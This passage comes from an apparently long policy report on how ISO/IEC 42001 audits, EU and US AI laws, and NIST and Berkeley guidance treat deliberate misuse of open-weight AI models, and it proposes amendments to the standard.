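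| Tests of an altered copy, a treatment plan, and a release criterion that the model met | No | None |
| The same tests and plan, but the provider published although the model had failed the criterion | Yes | Control A.6.2.5 and clause 8.3 |

An assessment that doesn't mention misuse is a nonconformity even under the narrow reading of "foreseeable misuse", which includes mistakes and shortcuts, so the auditor has to judge only how serious the omission is. If one team forgot a section that the company's template includes, the nonconformity is probably minor. If the template has no place for misuse, every assessment will omit it, and the auditor has good grounds for calling the nonconformity major.

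A file that covers careless users but not criminals is harder to judge. The broad reading, which includes deliberate misuse, is better for a public model, so the auditor should record a nonconformity. But she has to defend that finding under a clause that doesn't define its key term, and the company can appeal. An auditor who isn't sure might prefer to note an "opportunity for improvement", which the company can ignore, but the rules forbid this if she believes the company has failed to meet a requirement.

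A provider's risk file may have only one line on misuse, which scores the likelihood as 1 and accepts the risk. The auditor can't object simply because she would have refused the risk, since providers set their own risk criteria, but she can ask how the provider arrived at the score. If nobody can explain it, or if another team gave a similar model a 3 for no recorded reason, she should raise a nonconformity, because clause 6.1.2 requires valid and comparable results.

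If the provider had instead asked two chemists, recorded their reasons, and had an authorised manager accept the risk, the auditor would probably have to pass the entry in the register, even if it were just as short. Competent auditors could disagree about how much support a score needs to be "valid", so this is where the outcome depends most on who does the audit.

**Misuse tested and treated.** Here the provider trained a copy of the model to stop refusing, tested it on 200 chemistry questions, and set a limit of ten useful answers. If the copy gave 14 and the provider published the model anyway, the finding is that the provider released a model that exceeded this limit. The auditor should also check that the testers used the published version of the model, without the hosted service's filters.

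The auditor will find it much harder to judge whether the 200 questions were any good. She can check who wrote them and whether that person was qualified, or ask a technical expert to review them. If the questions were too easy or too remote from weapons work, the test could still pass the audit because the paperwork was in order.

IBM could have received zero nonconformities with several of these files. Its file could contain a thorough assessment of weapons misuse, or a short entry with a well-supported low score. It could also omit weapons entirely, if Schellman thought the seven risk categories were enough for models of Granite's size.

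### What can outsiders see?

ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid and what its scope is. In exceptional cases, a client can have some of this information restricted, for example for security reasons. People can search Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* by company, certificate number and standard.

Other public sources are incomplete. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives a date, 21 October 2025, and a general description of ISO/IEC 42001, but no scope or findings. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows which products come under various security and privacy standards, but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

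The statement of applicability would be more useful, and a customer can at least ask for the version named on the certificate. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* includes a document called "ISO SoA", but the title doesn't give the standard, and the surrounding text mentions only certificates for security and privacy. Anthropic invites readers to request copies of its compliance documents but doesn't say whether they include its statement of applicability.

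Impact assessments, risk assessments and audit reports usually stay private. The certification body must keep nearly everything it learns confidential unless the client consents to disclosure or the law or the certification rules require it. If the auditors see signs of an immediate and significant risk, the team leader must tell the client and, if possible, the certification body, which may end the audit. The rules do not require anyone to warn the public. Auditors who learned that a provider had knowingly accepted a serious nerve-agent risk would normally have to keep that confidential.

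This secrecy is useful because companies would hide their worst test results from an auditor who might publish them, and because the details could help a poisoner. But it also prevents outsiders from telling a careful misuse assessment from a careless one that passed the audit.

Outsiders can complain to the certification body. A researcher who has removed the safeguards from a certified developer's model in an afternoon could send in the evidence and ask whether the developer had assessed that possibility. The certification body must then consider whether the management system is effective, and it can audit the developer at short notice. It must suspend the certificate if the system has seriously or persistently failed to meet the requirements. But the researcher may learn little about the reasons for the decision, because the certification body decides with the developer and the researcher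 how much to make public.

Before signing a contract, a large customer such as a hospital or bank can ask the provider for the part of the impact assessment that covers misuse, and agree to keep it confidential. People who download the weights for free, and people who might be harmed by their misuse, are in a weaker position because they have no contract to negotiate.

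## Do laws or other guidance require more?

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a provider decide how much misuse risk to accept. A law, a contract or the provider's published promise can limit that choice. Several of the standard's clauses bring such duties into the management system, where an auditor can check them.

### How outside duties enter the management system

Clause 4.1 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition requires a provider to determine the external issues that affect its AI management system. A note gives legal requirements and regulators' guidelines as examples. Notes aren't binding, so clause 4.2 matters more. It requires the provider to determine which interested parties are relevant, what they require, and which of those requirements it will address through the management system.

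An interested party is anyone who can affect a decision, could be affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. This includes a regulator, and also a pensioner who might be cheated by a fraudster using the model. But if the pensioner wants the provider to keep the weights private, the provider can note that wish and then decide not to address it.

The provider has much less freedom with a law. Clause 5.2 requires its AI policy to include a commitment "to meet applicable requirements", and clause 6.2 requires its objectives to take those requirements into account. Legal duties about releasing models would also make it awkward to leave the release team out of the scope set under clause 4.3. In its statement of applicability, a provider may justify excluding a control on the ground that no external requirement calls for it, but it can't use that reason once a law requires the control.

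Clause 9.2.1 requires internal audits to check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to "the organization's own requirements for its AI management system". If a provider's management system requires it to test a maliciously fine-tuned copy of a model before publishing any weights, its internal auditors must check whether it ran that test.

A provider could try to avoid this by keeping its published safety policy outside the management system. That would be hard to defend for a policy about dangerous capabilities, because clause 5.2 requires the AI policy to refer to other company policies where relevant. Still, no clause requires a company to make every public promise part of the certified system's requirements, and an auditor would have to ask whether it had done so.

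Suppose Providers C and D hold the same certificate and plan to publish the same model. Both have assessed the risks from careless users but not from people who intend harm. A law requires C to assess weapons misuse, and C has publicly promised to test for it. D is under no such law and has made no such promise. D's auditor has to rely on the disputed meaning of "foreseeable misuse" in clause 6.1.4. C's auditor can instead ask how C is keeping its policy commitment to meet applicable requirements, and whether its internal auditors checked the promised tests. C therefore has less room to leave deliberate misuse out of its assessment.

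Even so, C's certificate would not show that it had obeyed the law. Under a note in ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets rules for certification bodies, a management system audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditor checks whether C has a working way of identifying and meeting its legal duties, but only a regulator or court can decide whether C has met them. Dhiman also treats neither certification nor legal conformity as a substitute for the other, partly because the EU AI Act imposes duties when a company places AI on the market, however mature its management system is.

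A legislature can give the standard legal weight. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act recognised ISO/IEC 42001, alongside NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as a basis for an affirmative defence, which the accused company has to prove. Colorado repealed and replaced that law in 2026.

### Which laws cover deliberate misuse?

Three laws address deliberate misuse of the most powerful general-purpose models. All three set their thresholds partly by the number of operations (calculations) used in training.

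| Law | Position in December 2026 | Threshold | Does it cover deliberate misuse? | Does it cover open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | The European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Yes | Yes, because the exemption for open-source models ends at this threshold |
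| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations; the main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | As in California | Yes, if it could cause a catastrophe | Yes |

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks. The Act's recitals mention intentional misuse and lower barriers to weapons development. They also list a model's release strategy and the potential to remove its guardrails among the factors that affect the risk, and both are directly relevant to open-weight models.

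These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how they have changed their risk assessments in response. Both companies hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A regulator can therefore demand reasoning that the certification rules normally keep private.

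In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers warn that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results and the amount of computing a company has used.

Providers can show that they meet the Act's duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which is more specific than ISO/IEC 42001 about who manages risk. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. They must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

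California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines this as the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It includes cyberattacks only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight, so it may not cover a hacker who directs the model step by step. It also would not cover thousands of small frauds, because they are separate incidents.

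California's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, which covers open-weight release. Developers must also explain how they incorporate international standards into their frameworks. A company could cite ISO/IEC 42001 in that explanation, but it would still have to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the standard doesn't require.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's approach. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature then agreed to replace that ban with requirements to publish frameworks and report incidents, which leaves more of the judgement to the developer, as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

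### Who falls below the thresholds?

A rule of thumb for language models shows which developers these laws reach. Training takes roughly six operations for each weight and each token of training text. An invented model with 100 billion weights, trained on 50 trillion tokens, would take about

6 × 100 billion × 50 trillion = 3 × 10^25 operations.

The EU AI Act would require the model's provider to assess deliberate misuse, but the model would not create any duties for the provider under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

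The largest Granite models that IBM described to Stanford had 30 billion weights. A model of that size would cross the European threshold only if its developer trained it on about

10^25 / (6 × 30 billion) ≈ 56 trillion tokens,

and the American thresholds only with ten times as much. Granite therefore probably falls below all three, unless the Commission designates it. For such a model, none of these laws requires the developer to assess deliberate misuse, so the meaning of "foreseeable misuse" in a voluntary standard could decide whether anyone checks.

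The amount of computing is also an imperfect guide to danger. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take

10^26 / 2^2 = 2.5 × 10^25

in two years, and a developer could then publish an equally capable model without crossing the American threshold. A legislature can lower its threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below 10^25, but both have to notice the problem first.

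### Why did Europe write a different standard?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not enough to meet this requirement, because the standard's goals and definitions do not match those of the Act. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard. Danish Standards' *questions from the webinar* also tells companies that the certificate is not enough, and adds that the European committee would base its text on ISO/IEC 42001.

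European standardisers published EN 18286:2026 in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, a German article that compares it with ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission announced on 19 October that the standard's reference had appeared in the EU's Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports. Companies that follow the standard therefore get a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that they meet the parts of the Act it covers.

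The consultation draft of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025) borrows some of ISO/IEC 42001's text, including most of the clause on nonconformities, but defines quality as meeting regulatory requirements. In ISO/IEC 42001, effectiveness means how far an organisation carries out its plans and achieves the planned results. Under the European draft, a management system is effective only if it and the AI it covers meet the draft's applicable requirements, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, so following a poor plan would not be enough.

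The draft also bases a product's intended purpose partly on promotional and sales material. A provider that calls its model a "business assistant" in the manual but advertises it to chemistry students would therefore have to count chemistry lessons as an intended use. But the draft copies the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, so it gives no more guidance on deliberate harm than the Act does.

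EN 18286 is of little use for general-purpose models. The draft's table matching it to the Act covers the articles on technical documentation, quality management and monitoring after sale, but omits the duties for models with systemic risk. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act treats a general-purpose model separately from an AI system built on it, and that the two often have different providers. A company that builds a recruitment tool on an open-weight model could use EN 18286 for the tool, but the model's developer could not use the standard to show that it had assessed weapons misuse.

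No equivalent standard exists for the model itself. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the code of practice, which does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### What does guidance on misuse recommend before release?

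NIST issued the second public draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in January 2025. The document is about people who deliberately use powerful models to cause harm, so a developer who follows it can't argue that criminals are outside its scope.

The draft recommends that developers describe which malicious actors might use the model and how. They should decide how much misuse risk they will tolerate, measure the risk with testers who try to defeat the safeguards, and deploy the model only once they have managed the risk adequately. The draft also considers how few options a developer has after making weights widely available. ISO/IEC 42001 requires risk criteria and assessment, but it doesn't require a provider to define an attacker or to test against one.

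The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (the Berkeley profile) comes from a group based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley. It recommends identifying "reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses, and abuses". Listing abuse separately avoids the dispute over whether misuse includes deliberate harm. The profile's examples include disinformation and help with cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

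The profile gives much more guidance to a provider that is about to publish weights. It recommends that the provider first offer the model without releasing its weights, until "no substantial risks or harms have emerged over a sufficient time period". The provider should publish the weights only when it has enough confidence in its management of safety risks, misuse and abuse. The largest and most capable models should have the longest and deepest evaluations. The profile does not specify how long the period should be or define enough confidence, so a provider in a hurry could still interpret both generously.

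If nobody causes harm during a period of hosted access, that is also only limited evidence that the weights are safe to release. The provider's filters and account bans may have prevented harm, and neither applies once someone downloads the weights. The waiting period is more useful when combined with tests of a copy of the model that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Other recommendations apply earlier. Developers should increase the computing used to train the most advanced models in small steps, for example by no more than three times between rounds of testing. A developer going from 10^24 to 10^26 operations would need at least five increases, because

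3^4 = 81 and 3^5 = 243,

and the whole increase is a factor of 100. It would therefore have several chances to discover a dangerous ability before it had a finished model to sell. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the provider choose when to test.

The profile also repeats advice from NIST's general risk framework that, where catastrophic risks are present, an organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage them. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an authorised manager could accept the same risk.

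It also assigns responsibility differently. An organisation should take on the risk work for which it has substantially better information or abilities than others in the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model has the training data, the unfiltered model and the staff who built it, so the developer could not leave weapons testing to the people who download the weights.

| Before publishing weights | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Berkeley profile |
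|---|---|---|---|
| Consider people who intend harm | Required on the broad reading of "foreseeable misuse" | Recommended | Recommended |
| Test the model against attackers | Left to the provider | Recommended | Recommended |
| Allow for the fact that nobody can recall the weights | Not mentioned | Recommended | Recommended |
| Try hosted access first | Not mentioned | One possible precaution | Recommended |
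| Can a company obtain a certificate? | Yes | No | No |

Both guides are voluntary, so a company can praise them in public and then ignore them. Combining them with ISO/IEC 42001 would give a better result than using either the guidance or the standard alone. A note to clause 6.1.3 of the standard allows organisations to take controls from existing sources. A provider that adopts the Berkeley profile's staged release as a control has to implement it, and its auditors can check the release dates.

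### What would close the gap?

Three short additions to ISO/IEC 42001 would remove most of the uncertainty about deliberate misuse.

The most important change would be to define foreseeable misuse in clause 3. The definition could read "use of an AI system that the organization did not intend but can reasonably predict, including use by people who intend harm or know that the use is unlawful". Clause 6.1.4 already requires the impact assessment to cover foreseeable misuse, so under this definition an assessment that covered only mistakes and shortcuts would clearly be a nonconformity.

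Annex C's list of risk sources should also include malicious use. The new entry would not be binding, but a small team preparing for an audit would at least see it.

The third addition would be a control on irreversible release, next to the one on deployment. Before such a release, a provider would have to set release criteria, test what a capable attacker could make from the model, and record why a reversible form of access would not serve the purpose. The control should apply whatever licence the provider uses.

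These changes would not limit how much risk a company may accept, so it could still accept the risk of a nerve-agent attack and publish the weights. It would have to test an altered copy of the model first, unless it excluded the new control with a justification that its auditor could examine. It could no longer claim that criminals were outside the assessment. People who think companies should not set their own limits on mass-casualty risks will find this too weak, and will need a law or a stricter standard.

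### Objections to changing the standard

Cost is a serious objection for small and open-source developers. Publishing a file of weights costs very little, while hosting a model takes servers and staff, so a control that favours reversible access also favours rich companies. The Berkeley profile applies to open-weight developers of any size but leaves out small, narrow-purpose systems. The new control could make a similar distinction. The developer of a model that only recognises crop diseases could explain in a paragraph why an attacker would gain nothing from it. A small company with a model that can plan cyberattacks would face a real expense, which it could reduce by letting a cloud company host the model during a trial period. Even so, some such companies would probably publish later or not at all.

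The Berkeley profile says open release has great value, but argues that a developer can provide many of its benefits by giving outside reviewers access or by publishing smaller models. These alternatives work for research that needs only limited access, but not for a hospital that wants to run the most capable available model on its own computers.

Another objection, that the law already covers the worst misuse, is weaker for providers below the legal thresholds. These laws don't require them to run weapons tests, so they have little to duplicate. Providers above the thresholds could use the same weapons tests for their regulator and their certification auditor. Dhiman recommends one shared set of controls and evidence, warning that separate programmes for certification, risk management and legal compliance lead to duplicated controls and avoidable cost. Laws can also change quickly. Colorado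 repealed the act that recognised ISO/IEC 42001, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the supporting standards were late.

The best objection is that ISO/IEC 42001 has to suit every kind of organisation. According to its introduction, it avoids specific guidance on management processes, and few certified companies will publish the weights of a powerful model. A separate standard for general-purpose models could cover attackers and tests in more detail. But a company could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate without following it, just as companies can today without following the impact assessment guidance in ISO/IEC 42005.

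The standard already covers a subject that matters much more to some organisations than to others: Clause 4.1 requires every certified organisation to determine whether climate change is a relevant issue. A company that uses AI to sort holiday requests can answer briefly, while one that builds enormous data centres should have more to write. Deliberate misuse could be handled the same way. The definition and the new risk source would add little work for most organisations, and those that never publish models could exclude the release control in one line.

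### Is a revision under way?

A new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 does not seem close. European bodies adopted the 2023 text unchanged in March 2026, and Dr. Datenschutz reports that a German version is now available. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, so a review is due by the end of 2028.

The committee could act sooner by issuing an amendment, a short document that changes part of a standard. ISO used amendments in 2024 to add the climate-change wording to many of its older management standards. In the meantime, a provider can write the definition, the risk source and the release control into its own AI management system. Clause 9.2.1 would then require its internal auditors to check whether it had followed them.
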